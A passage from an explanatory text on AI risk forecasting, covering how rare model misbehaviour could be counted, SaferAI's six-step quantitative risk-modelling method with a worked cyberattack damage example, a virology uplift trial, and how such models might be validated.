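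A skeptic who suspected a 21-fold error would need only about 4,000 independent conversations to reject the prediction at the 5% level. The same error in a yearly forecast of a rare disaster could take lifetimes to expose. The behaviour of widely used models is therefore one of the few subjects on which a forecaster can build a long record of rare events, but the record would cover only the kinds of use that somebody counts. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's models through its API, and conversations with attached files. They also found that public collections of chats give weaker but still useful predictions, so outsiders could make their own forecasts.

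### Testing one number in a risk model

Misbehaviour in a conversation is still several steps away from harm in the world. Risk models try to cover those steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by the organisation SaferAI, set out a procedure with six steps. The modeller

1. chooses scenarios, such as a type of cyberattack by a type of attacker,
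2. breaks each scenario down into numbers that somebody can estimate,
3. estimates those numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI,
4. picks indicators of what AI adds, such as benchmark scores,
5. asks experts how each indicator should change the numbers,
6. combines everything by simulation into a range of possible harm.

The expected damage from cyberattacks depends mainly on how many attackers there are, how often each tries, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Suppose 50 groups each try four times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 10%, the expected damage doubles to $40 million.

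Researchers can check the success rate with an uplift trial. They give one group an AI model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how many people in each group complete a task. In one such trial, with novices in virology, forecasters predicted a success rate of 27%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. A risk model that used the forecast for that stage would have overstated the final risk about fivefold if all its other numbers were right.

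The trial's result cannot show whether the other numbers were right, such as how many people want to attempt an attack or how fast a pathogen would spread. Its estimate of the success rate is also imprecise. If five of 100 participants succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The result is also for the AI model that the participants used, and a better model may replace it within months.

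Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on actual harm to check such models against. One exception they mention is biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk. As a rough check on the final result, they propose that a model's makers review it if it predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold but the yearly totals hardly change.

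Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on did not agree on what standard of validation a model of AI risk should meet. In fields such as flood insurance, modellers compare predictions with past losses. No such losses exist for AI catastrophes, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. The participants suggested checking how strongly a model's result depends on each input. If changing an input from 1% to 10% hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. This check helps researchers decide which input to test next, but a model whose result barely changes with its inputs can still be wrong.

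They also saw promise in checking parts of a model with controlled trials. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's results with the model's estimates before using those results to update the model. If the modeller first adjusts her estimates to match the trial, they will agree with its results however poor the original estimates were.
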